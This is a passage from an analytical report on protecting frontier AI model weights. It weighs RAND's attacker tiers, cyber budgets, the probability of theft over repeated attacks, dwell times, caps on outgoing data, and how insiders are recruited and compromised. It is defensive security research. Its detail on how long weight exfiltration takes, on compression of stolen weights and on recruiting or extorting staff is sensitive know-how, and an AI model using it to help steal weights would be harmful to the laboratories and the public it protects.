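Going by these figures, the United States could pay for RAND's 100 operations, China could staff them, and North Korea could do neither on its alleged budget. But all of the figures have problems.

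The American totals are the best documented, but they cover much more than attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) explains that the $5.4 billion also pays for training, defence and missions that look for intruders on allies' networks. The Pentagon has historically submitted the details of such programmes in a classified annex, so outsiders can't work out the share for offence. The totals also vary between reports. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, put the 2027 request at nearly $20.5 billion for all cyber activities, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. Another MeriTalk article, *From Golden Dome to Drones*, put the total at $11.3 billion and Cyber Command's share at about $2.1 billion. The command's head told the Senate that it controls nearly $4 billion, which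 is closer to the higher figure (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

RAND also cites 231 American operations in 2011, a figure from the same leaked documents as GENIE. If each had reached OC4's ceilings, together they would have cost $2.3 billion and required 23,100 people, so most were presumably much smaller. The Japan Times describes them as offensive operations and treats GENIE's implants separately, although the implants look more like the first step of a theft. The figure shows that a leading state can run hundreds of operations in a year, but not that it can run a hundred of OC4's size. Newer counts don't help much, since Rudd's count for 2025 was of more than two dozen defensive missions on partners' networks.

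The North Korean figure is much weaker. It comes from a defector's 2015 interview with the BBC and assumes that the regime spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on hacking. *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), testimony by the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, cites an estimate that North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. This is income rather than spending, but it is at least two and a half times the alleged hacking budget. If the regime reinvested the money, the programme could grow well beyond that budget. An OC5 operation would also be more affordable than its $1 billion ceiling suggests, because $1 billion spread over three years is about $333 million a year, or 42 to 83 percent of the alleged budget.

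There are two estimates of how many hackers China has, but none of how much it spends on them. RAND's figure of more than 175,000 comes from a remark by the director of the FBI, who only implied it. Lahav and Nevo's figure of more than 100,000 comes from interviews with people from the intelligence community and counts only attackers employed directly by the state. Neither estimate measures how many of these hackers could work on something as difficult as stealing a laboratory's weights.

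Chinese agencies also hire private companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's March 2025 announcement, *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking*, alleges that one of them, i-Soon, had over 100 employees at times, took in tens of millions of dollars between about 2016 and 2023, and worked for at least 43 bureaus of two Chinese ministries. No court has tested these allegations. If "tens of millions" means as much as $80 million, i-Soon earned about $10 million a year, so the whole company was about the size of one OC4 operation. But it was attacking many targets at once, and its alleged victims include the US Defense Intelligence Agency and the foreign ministries of India and South Korea, so each job must have been far below OC4's ceilings.

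i-Soon allegedly charged its customers between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A bureau with no hackers of its own could thus get into a sensitive inbox for no more than an OC3 budget, because i-Soon had already paid for the staff and tools. Stealing a model's weights is harder than reading someone's email, so the price doesn't carry over. It does show that what a state spends on one target can be a small part of what the attack relies on.

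An attacker also needs time to turn extra money into skill. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon cyber reform effort stumbles out the gate* (2026), a commentary, says that the US military's hacking teams had still not reached the expected maturity after more than a decade of work, and that Congress had stepped in four years earlier. Rudd says the teams now meet their readiness standards but are too small for the threat. Sutton told Congress that the Pentagon had struggled to recruit suitable people and to keep its best operators, who can earn more in private companies. MeriTalk reports that she expects giving operators "more time on keyboard" to help more than enlarging the force.

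### Why planners still use budgets

The best argument for keeping budgets in the tier definitions despite these problems is that skill and infrastructure are described more vaguely. RAND calls OC3's infrastructure "major" and OC4's "vast", and two readers could disagree about where one ends and the other begins. A dollar figure sets a clear boundary, which leaves a company little room to stretch it to claim a higher security level.

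A budget also lets planners compare very different kinds of attack. A bribe, a zero-day and a rented server all have a price, so a planner can consider what mix of them an attacker could afford. Outsiders can check some of these prices. If Apple offers $2 million for a certain attack and nobody claims the reward, that is some evidence that the attack is hard to find, though a researcher who found it might have sold it to a broker instead.

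The defence works better for the tiers' own figures, which are public and fixed, than for real attackers' budgets, which are mostly secret. A dollar also buys more in some countries than in others. OC4's $100,000 per person might be several times a hacker's salary in one country and less than one salary in another. But the budget is only one part of each tier's definition, and it becomes a problem when someone shortens the whole definition to "a $10 million attacker".

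### Evidence for a better measure

The number of working zero-days an attacker holds may be the most promising alternative to budget, because OC3 and OC4 differ sharply in this number but have the same budget per person. RAND's scores can't show whether it predicts success better, because money, staff, time and infrastructure all increase together from OC3 to OC4. Testing this would require varying those factors separately.

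A laboratory could use hired testers to compare budget with other predictors of an attacker's success. It would give several equally skilled teams the same target and the same number of weeks. Half of them would get $1 million and no tools, and the other half $100,000 and twenty zero-days. The laboratory could simulate the zero-days by letting those teams run code on twenty of its machines, so it wouldn't have to buy them. If the teams with less money got closer to the weights more often, the number of zero-days would be a better predictor than budget. Further rounds could test a valid login or an extra six months in the same way. State powers, such as control of a country's telephone network, would be much harder to test because the laboratory couldn't give them to testers.

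Real events could also show whether budget predicts success. If Operation Zero's customers began breaking into targets that had defeated them before, without spending more, the stolen Trenchant tools would be a likely explanation. The American budget request for cyber operations, which rose by 43 percent between 2026 and 2027, offers another possible test. If Congress grants the money and the teams' results improve only after their operators have had years of practice, experience predicts success better than spending does. If results improve soon after the money arrives, with the same people and tools, that would be evidence for using budget as a measure.

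## How the length and number of attacks change the risk

The durations in RAND's tier definitions, from several days to several years, measure how long the attackers work. A laboratory also needs to know how long an intruder could stay in its systems unnoticed and how long the stolen material would keep its value. Suppose a gang prepares for four months, then copies files for six weeks before anyone notices, and the laboratory will replace the stolen model in a year. The tier's duration covers only the five and a half months of work. The laboratory has little control over how long the gang prepares, but it can shorten the six weeks with better monitoring, or limit outgoing data so that six weeks is too short to copy the model.

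### From one operation to many

RAND's feasibility scores and security levels both concern a single operation. If a system stops 90 percent of OC4 operations, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

| Share of operations the system stops | Chance of a theft after 1 operation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
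| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

A system that stops only six operations in ten will more likely than not lose the weights within two attempts.

The same formula gives the success rate a laboratory's defence needs. For an 80 percent chance of no theft over 20 attempts, each attempt must fail with probability 0.8^(1/20), or about 98.9 percent, so the defence can let through only about one attempt in ninety. For a 90 percent chance of no theft, the required failure probability rises to about 99.5 percent.

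Repeated attempts also make RAND's feasibility cut-off less reliable. An attack vector with a 15 percent chance of success counts as infeasible, but ten independent attempts would have an 80 percent chance of at least one success.

### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, attackers learn from failure and defenders fix the weaknesses they find. The table shows how much these changes could affect the risk over ten attempts if the first has a 10 percent chance of success. The rates of change are illustrative.

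| Assumption | Chance of at least one theft in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| The attempts are independent | 65% |
| Attackers learn, and their chance rises by two percentage points each time | 88% |
| The defender learns, and the attackers' chance halves each time | 19% |
| The system has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that every attacker would find, and is otherwise secure | 10% |

The last row is easy to overlook. An expert who says that a system stops 90 percent of attacks may mean that one attack in ten succeeds, or that the expert is 90 percent sure the system stops them all. In the second case, further attempts add no risk, because they all succeed or all fail. Most expert estimates probably mix the two meanings, so the 65 percent figure, which assumes independent attempts, may be too high even if nobody learns from earlier attempts.

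There is good evidence that attackers reuse access. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, part of Google. In 30 percent of ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier break-in, often by another group. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the share across all kinds of intrusion at 10 percent. The median time between one group's break-in and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An OC3 gang with such a partner effectively starts with some access, although the tier's definition gives outsiders none.

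Defenders can learn only from attacks they notice. In 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43 percent in 2024. In the rest, the victim heard from an outsider or the attacker. Attempts to remove an attacker can also fail. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system) that routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups. A laboratory that thinks it has ended an attack may therefore still have the attacker inside, able to start another.

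### How many operations one laboratory might face

RAND's figure of more than 100 OC4 operations a year could apply to each of the top cyber-capable nations or to all of them together. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, treats it as a worldwide total, though the more natural reading is probably that each nation can run that many. Either way, the figure is the number of operations these nations can run, and RAND doesn't estimate how many they aim at AI companies.

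The next table shows how much the answer depends on that missing number. It assumes that operations are independent and, for the larger total, that four nations each run 100 of them.

| Operations a year, all targets | Share aimed at one laboratory | Operations against it | Yearly chance of theft if it stops 90% | If it stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 41% | 5% |
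| 400 | 1% | 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 400 | 5% | 20 | 88% | 18% |

British figures give a rough sense of how often states mount attacks. IOActive (2026), a security company, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure in the year to May 2026. The centre's head believed that hostile states were behind about 75 percent of them, or roughly 150. Those incidents were spread across a whole country's infrastructure, and many were presumably much smaller than an OC4 operation. A leading AI laboratory is a more attractive target than most utilities, but it still seems more likely to face a few OC4 operations a year than twenty.

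The tier definitions also make twenty independent operations from one state unlikely. Ten OC4 operations against the same laboratory would use up to 1,000 people and $100 million, which is OC5's headcount and a tenth of its budget. The state would presumably coordinate the teams, so the laboratory would face something closer to one OC5 operation than ten separate OC4 ones. Independent attempts are more likely to come from different states, or from the same state in different years. At two attempts a year, a laboratory would face ten in five years.

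Amateurs attack more often, but their attempts are more alike. If a laboratory stopped 99.9 percent of OC1 operations and faced 1,000 a year, the formula would give a 63 percent chance that at least one got through. But many amateurs use the same public tools against the same known flaws, so a defence that stops one will probably stop nearly all the others.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

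Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery "dwell time". Mandiant found a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. That figure is too low for a laboratory worried about theft, because it includes extortionists, who want the victim to know about the break-in. In ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves 44 percent of the time. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Koreans who had got hired as IT workers. The average was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that attackers hide on network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor.

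A year-long OC4 operation could therefore get in, lose its access after 122 days, and still have time to try again.

RAND goes further and states that "most APTs persist for years before discovery", where APTs (advanced persistent threats) are skilled attackers who stay in a target's systems for a long time. But it cites a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart of how long zero-days last, and a flaw can stay secret for years even if each intruder who uses it stays only briefly. Mandiant's cases are better evidence that some intruders stay for more than a year, but they don't show that most do. But Mandiant can only count discovered intrusions, so its medians leave out the best-hidden ones.

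Evidence is also lost during long intrusions, because many organisations keep their activity logs for 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for 393 days, the records of the first 303 are gone, and the victim may never learn how the intruder got in or how much data they took. Mandiant recommends storing logs centrally for much longer, partly because victims without proof of what the intruder took have to assume the worst.

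### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

A limit on outgoing data caps that worst case. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than that, whatever the method. At 10 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte model takes 200 days to copy. That is longer than many OC3 operations, which last "several months", but shorter than the year an OC4 operation has. An intruder who stayed for 393 days would have time to copy nearly two such models.

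The 200 days is the time needed to copy the whole file. If the useful part is ten times smaller, as RAND advises planners to assume, copying it would take 20 days, which even an OC2 operation of several weeks could manage. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that smaller files could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

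Brown and colleagues treat a theft as successful if the thief finishes before the defender notices. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the thief each day and the copying takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Mandiant's dwell-time figures can provide rough values for p.

| Dwell time | Implied daily chance of detection | Chance of copying for 200 days unnoticed | For 20 days |
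|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 days (all cases) | 4.8% | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| Median of 122 days (espionage) | 0.6% | 32% | 89% |
| Average of 393 days (BRICKSTORM) | 0.25% | 60% | 95% |

These percentages probably overstate the thief's chances, since steadily sending out data is easier to notice than lying low. But they show that a limit of 10 gigabytes a day depends heavily on good monitoring, especially if the thief needs only a tenth of the file.

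A much tighter limit on outgoing data can work without any monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the laboratory set its hardware limit based on the size of the model and how long it wants to be safe. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending two terabytes would take about 570 years, and a copy a tenth of the size would still take 57.

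RAND also suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. A single dishonest researcher would need 167 years to copy a two-terabyte model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 40 months, or four months for a model a tenth of the size. The quota therefore protects much better against one insider than against an attacker who has taken over the accounts system. RAND's suggested limit on total output is far stricter, at 1 percent of the model's size a year. For the two-terabyte model, that is 20 gigabytes, which 50 researchers using their full quotas would use up in 12 days. A laboratory can't follow both example limits as written, and the overall limit is the safer one to keep.

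RAND reports a "heated debate" among experts about whether such limits are practical. Some said they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use. The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A company with millions of customers has to send out a lot of text, while a laboratory using a model for its own research can keep most of the output inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarising results before they leave the protected area and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a design in which the strongest model sends only very short answers to a weaker one, which writes the full text for the user. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

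The limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and Thiergart and colleagues say laboratories need other controls where it isn't. The limit also covers only the connections it is built into. Someone who walks out with a disk can take two terabytes in an afternoon, so the disks that Thiergart and colleagues would allow for large transfers need separate protection.

### Secrets that are too short to slow down

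Limits on outgoing data do little to protect a short algorithmic insight. Dean compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of important research secrets and says the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth, but these figures give a ratio of two billion. Even the server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour would release the kilobyte in nine seconds. Some insights are much longer, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but 50,000 lines of 40 characters total only two megabytes, which would take five hours to send at the same rate. A researcher could also reveal an insight in conversation, which a limit on connections can't prevent.

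These insights lack what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "size defense". Some are protected instead because they soon lose their value. An insight can stay valuable for a few weeks or several years, depending on how quickly the field moves on and how soon someone else makes the same discovery.

An insight that matters for less time has to survive fewer attacks. Suppose a laboratory faces 20 independent attempts a year and has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. An insight that matters for three months faces five attempts and has a 59 percent chance of staying secret that long. One that matters for a year faces all 20 and has a 12 percent chance.

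This helps less against a spy who stays in place. A laboratory keeps producing new insights, and someone with lasting access can pass on each one while it is fresh. Dean's target for secrets accounts for this by requiring every month that no more than one kilobyte leak from the most important ten kilobytes of the past month's information.

### Setting a target for a fixed period

Dean also rewrites RAND's security levels for weights as probabilities. A laboratory reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching tier of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. This is clearer than RAND's "can likely thwart" because people who disagree about a system can compare their estimates.

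But two months is much shorter than an OC4 operation. If the attackers continued for a year, with an independent 5 percent chance of success in each two-month period, their overall chance of success would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent. Dean's target also leaves out how many operations the laboratory should expect. A complete target would specify the tier, the number of operations, the period, the asset and the probability. For example, a laboratory might aim for an 80 percent chance that nobody steals its weights in two years, assuming ten OC4 operations a year. The LessWrong exchange about SL5 uses the same period but doesn't state the number of attacks explicitly.

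It is very hard to prove that a system meets such a target. The laboratory would first have to justify the figure of ten operations a year. If the true number were twenty, a system that just met the target would have only a 64 percent chance of lasting two years. Laboratories can't count attacks they don't notice. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they would have to be willing to share what they know.

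The laboratory would also have to show that it stops 98.9 percent of operations. To be 95 percent confident of this from tests alone, it would need about 270 independent test attacks without a theft. If each test were as large as a full OC4 operation, together they would cost $2.7 billion and take 27,000 person-years.

Testing the layers of defence separately would need far fewer attacks. If an attacker has to get through two independent layers, each needs to stop only about 89.5 percent of attempts for the pair to reach the same total. About 27 tests of each layer, or 54 in all, would roughly support that claim if no attack got through. This works only if the layers are independent. If one stolen administrator's password opens both, the separate tests would overstate how much protection the two layers provide together.

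A limit on outgoing data is much easier to check. Engineers can measure how much data a connection carries and calculate how long a theft over it would take. If the limit were about 270 megabytes a day, stealing even a copy one-tenth the size of a two-terabyte model would take two years. The laboratory could promise that minimum time without knowing how many attackers there are or how skilled they are, provided that no attacker can bypass the limiting hardware or carry a disk out.

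## Where insiders belong and how often staff are compromised

A laboratory's own staff are the people best placed to carry a disk out of it. RAND defines OC1 and OC2 attackers as having no prior access, so even a trainee with a valid login but no money or hacking skill falls in OC3, the same tier as a criminal gang of ten with $1 million.

### Testing the OC3 grouping

RAND justifies grouping insiders with gangs by saying that both take a comparable investment to stop. Some measures do work against both, but RAND gives no cost figures for either, so readers have to rely on its experts' judgement.

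Anthropic's ASL-3 standard counts against grouping insiders with criminal gangs. It excludes sophisticated insiders but not criminal gangs, which suggests that Anthropic finds these insiders harder or more expensive to stop. The standard does cover an unsophisticated employee with a grudge, so this is evidence only about more capable insiders.

The grouping also affects the order in which a company builds its defences. Protection against both insiders and well-known criminal gangs starts at SL3, but a new laboratory has insiders from its first hire, while such a gang may take years to notice it. A laboratory that works through the levels in order will not address insiders until it also addresses gangs. It could sensibly bring forward a few SL3 measures, such as requiring a second person to approve any copying of the weights.

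A more serious problem appears when the insider has outside help.

| Insider | Outside support | Tier under RAND's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| A disgruntled engineer acting alone | None | OC3 |
| An engineer bribed by a gang | Ten professionals and up to $1 million | OC3 |
| An engineer recruited by an intelligence agency | 100 people and up to $10 million | OC4 |
| An agent planted in a top-priority state operation | 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | OC5 |

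The first two cases are in the same tier, though the second is clearly more dangerous because it combines an engineer who knows where the weights are and can give access to them with a gang that knows how to hide the theft. A system that would stop either of them alone might fail against both together. RAND's experts may have allowed for this when they drew up the SL3 protections, but the feasibility scores don't reflect it because each score covers a single attack vector.

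Each tier includes the ones below it, so a laboratory planning for OC4 should assume that a state may already have someone inside.

A planner could avoid the confusion by naming the inside help separately, as in "OC3 with one insider". The design basis threat for American nuclear plants already combines outside attackers with an insider in this way. This would make the list of attackers longer, but a regulator would need to include only the combinations it wanted laboratories to withstand.

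### How attackers recruit and plant staff

RAND scored bribery and planted job candidates as follows.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A gang and an ordinary state operation each have a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery against an average technology company. If they plant a job candidate instead, the gang's chance is at most 20 percent and the state's is 40 to 60 percent. An OC5 operation has a chance above 80 percent with either method.

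According to RAND, recruiters usually start by looking for someone who has access and is vulnerable or influential. They might approach that person with a business offer, at a conference or through a romance. They can pretend to work for anyone and to want almost anything, so a target who reports the approach may have nothing useful to tell the company. They can also fit the story to the target's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear about a plan to slow it down, and one who wants the company to be more open might hear about a plan to expose it. The payment may also look innocent, such as a fee for trying out a new product.

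Extortion can begin when a recruiter asks an employee for a single file that seems harmless. Once the employee has copied it, the recruiter explains that this was a serious offence and threatens to report it unless the employee keeps helping.

Planting someone takes longer, because the attacker first trains an agent to be a strong candidate. But many companies look for similar qualities, so a state can train people before it has chosen a target. One of RAND's examples, Marcus Klingberg, became deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute while passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

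The jump in the bribery score from 1 to 4 at OC3 may exaggerate the difference between small and large attackers. RAND's category covers "cooperation" as well as bribes, including employees who act on a grudge or a cause of their own. Since OC3 includes insiders, part of its score may reflect people who would cooperate without a bribe. RAND also notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them, which doesn't require $1 million.

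The later study of algorithmic insights supports the same conclusion. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every tier, including amateurs. Much of the difference is probably due to the type of asset, because a researcher can give away an idea in conversation without meaning to, while someone has to copy a model's weights deliberately.

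The low score for gangs that plant candidates also looks less secure than it did in 2024. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing, said it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Applying for a job isn't the same as getting it, but Mandiant has investigated cases in which North Koreans got jobs at other companies this way. They had a state behind them, so these cases don't contradict RAND's scores, but they suggest that a false identity can sometimes replace years of training, and a gang could afford one.

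### How many insiders to assume

RAND's tiers limit an attacker's money and people but give no rate of insider compromise, the share of people with access who are working for an attacker. Some security rules instead imply a number of insiders to plan for. In the 1990s, American nuclear plants had to plan for one passive insider. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires guarding that neither one person nor two together can get past without approval, which amounts to planning for two insiders working together. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that house the SL5 network, which would stop one dishonest person but not a pair.

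Designers can use a number of this kind to decide how many people must approve an action. A rate helps them judge whether the number is high enough for a laboratory of a given size. As with repeated attacks, if each of n people has an independent chance p of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses p = 0.5 percent, or one person in 200, purely as an illustration.

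| People with access | At least one compromised | Two or more compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% |

At this rate, a laboratory where 1,000 people can copy the weights almost certainly has an insider among them. Cutting the number to 50 lowers the chance to 22 percent. If copying also takes two people, an attacker needs two insiders among the 50, and the chance of that is 2.6 percent. Requiring two people without cutting access would achieve very little, because the 1,000 would almost certainly include two insiders.

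RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They may partly have been disagreeing about p, the chance that any one person is compromised. With 20 people at 0.5 percent each, the chance that at least one is compromised is roughly 10 percent, about the same as with 1,000 people at 0.01 percent each.

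| Assumed rate | At least one among 1,000 | At least one among 50 | Two or more among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 2% | Over 99.9% | 64% | 26% |

Someone who believes the bottom row would want three or more approvals, while someone who believes the top row might leave access almost as it is. RAND suggests reducing the conflict by giving most researchers software that lets them use the weights but not copy them. The laboratory then has to count only the people who can get around that software.

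Two insiders among 50 people can carry out a theft together only if they find out about each other or have a recruiter who knows both, and if one can approve the other's request. If employees choose their own approvers, the pair can act at once. If the laboratory instead picks one of the other 49 people at random after the request is submitted, the second insider gets it only about 2 percent of the time, and an honest approver would see the other attempts.

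For operations on the weights, Thiergart and colleagues also require at least one of the two people to be a "custodian" from the most carefully vetted group. Suppose ten of the 50 people are custodians. At a compromise rate of 0.5 percent, the chance that the staff include a compromised custodian and a second compromised person is about 1 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for any two compromised people. This assumes that custodians are as likely to be compromised as anyone else. Better vetting might make them less likely to be, but an attacker has more reason to approach them.

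### Why compromised staff are not independent

Recruiters choose people for their access, but the formula treats insiders as if they turned up at random. If an attacker has time to approach ten people, and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 40 percent. That chance is the same whether the laboratory gives access to 1,000 people or to 50, because the attacker can find ten suitable targets either way.

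In this example, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 raises the rate of compromise from 0.05 percent to 1 percent, because the attacker still recruits half a person on average. A planner who kept the same p after the cut would overestimate the benefit. The cut would still help, because the laboratory can vet, train and support 50 people much better than 1,000, and can warn them that they are likely targets. But these measures would have to make each person less likely to agree, since the smaller number alone wouldn't reduce the risk until fewer than ten people were left.

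Several colleagues may be vulnerable to the same approach if they are friends, hold the same political views or have relatives whom the same government can threaten. RAND gives the example of a recruiter who appeals to fears about fast AI progress. Many people at a laboratory might share those fears, so a recruiter who persuades one of them could persuade several.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some cause or campaign reaches the staff. If it does, each person has a 5 percent chance of being compromised; otherwise nobody is. The average rate is still 0.5 percent.

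| 50 people, average rate of 0.5% | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised | 22% | 9% |
| Two or more compromised | 2.6% | 7% |
| A second insider, given that there is one | 12% | 78% |

The shared cause makes the laboratory less likely to have any insider, but nearly three times as likely to have two. Two-person approval is therefore weaker than the formula for independent insiders implies. A laboratory can recover some protection by pairing people from different teams who don't know each other well. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on also suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

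The word "compromised" is ambiguous. An employee who helps a fake charity or tests a fake product may not know an attacker is involved, and RAND adds that much insider risk comes from people who make mistakes. A rate that counts only deliberate spies will be lower than one that counts everyone whose access an attacker can use, so a planner needs to decide which rate p stands for.

### What known cases reveal about the rate

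Estimating how often staff are compromised requires the number of people compromised and the number who had similar access. Too few AI cases have reached the courts to establish the first number, and those cases don't provide the second.

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a jury convicted in 2026 of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. On 20 August the judge overturned part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding the convictions for trade-secret theft (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

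Ding's case supports RAND's decision not to rank insiders by skill or money, because a feeble and disorganised thief still took trade secrets from one of the world's largest technology companies. It also shows that classification can be uncertain. Ding fits OC3 as a lone insider under the judge's findings, but the same theft might have counted as part of an OC4 operation if prosecutors had proved collusion with the government.

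The US government has continued to treat the case as a foreign threat. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The second case is more recent, and the allegations are unproven. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI employee on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors say the employee, an engineer, hid a recorder in a conference room to gather details about the company and planned to fly to Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026).

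Prosecutors also allege links to the Saudi state. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports allegations that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the United States. The FBI was considering charges of economic espionage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. Contacts and plane tickets would not by themselves prove that a government had ordered the recording, because an employee might have planned to offer secrets to a state that hadn't asked for them.

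If the allegations are true, the target was private conversation, which a limit on outgoing data and a two-person rule for copying the weights would not protect. The laboratory would have to search its rooms and restrict who can enter them, and it might not do this if it had planned only for the theft of a model.

Neither case gives a useful rate. One accused employee at a company with, say, 5,000 staff would be 0.02 percent, a twenty-fifth of the illustrative rate. But that count can be too low because it misses anyone who wasn't caught and charged, including any suspect the company quietly dismissed. It can also be too high, because an accusation isn't proof.

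Government agencies have a longer history of insider cases, and these show that a count of known spies can miss people who go undetected for years. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade before she was caught.

Suppose an agency with 10,000 cleared staff catches one spy every two years, each after six years of activity. On average, three spies who will eventually be caught are active at any time, or 0.03 percent of the staff. If another three are active whom the agency will never catch, the true rate is 0.06 percent. A rate of 0.5 percent would mean 50 active spies in the same agency.

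These figures are invented, but they show that a study would need the number of people with clearances, the number of known spies, how long each spy was active, and an estimate of how many escaped detection, which is the hardest to obtain. Dividing several decades of convictions by the number of people cleared today would be misleading, because many more people held clearances over the whole period.

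Well-known cases can't show how often staff are compromised. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists six Americans who misused their access, including FBI agent Robert Hanssen, National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden, and Montes. Five of the six had access to classified information, so government vetting sometimes fails. But the authors chose famous examples, and the list leaves out everyone who held a clearance and did nothing wrong.

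Even an accurate compromise rate for government staff might not apply to an AI laboratory. The government screens its people more thoroughly than a private employer can, which should make its rate lower. It also employs far more people, most of whom know nothing that a foreign state would make a special effort to steal. A laboratory's 50 weight custodians might be as attractive to a foreign recruiter as a few senior intelligence officers.

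The companies are acting as if the threat is real. Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* report of November 2026, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, most employees can't enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. These steps show what the companies fear, but the companies could be responding to a few alarming cases as easily as to secret evidence of many.

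### What a private employer can check

The American government can investigate its staff in ways that a laboratory can't. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, describe up to six steps:

1. The agency makes a conditional job offer and, if the job requires a clearance, sponsors the applicant.
2. The applicant fills in a detailed questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints.
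3. The agency checks credit, identity, citizenship, and federal financial and law enforcement databases.
4. An investigator verifies the answers and may interview the applicant and other people.
5. A trained official decides whether the applicant is eligible. Some agencies also require a polygraph, or a medical or psychological exam.
6. An automated system keeps checking the person for signs of risk, including foreign travel, suspicious payments and criminal activity.

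A laboratory can't put its engineers through this process on its own, because a government agency has to sponsor each clearance and the applicant must need classified information for official duties. An engineer who guards a commercial model may have a more sensitive job than many cleared officials and still not qualify, because the model isn't classified. Laboratories with government contracts can get clearances for some staff, but not necessarily for the people who control the weights.

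Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute with five sensitivity levels, based on what each job gives access to. Everyone would complete a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the laboratory would check the answers against sources that private employers may lawfully use. For the top two levels, it would also interview applicants and people who know them. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

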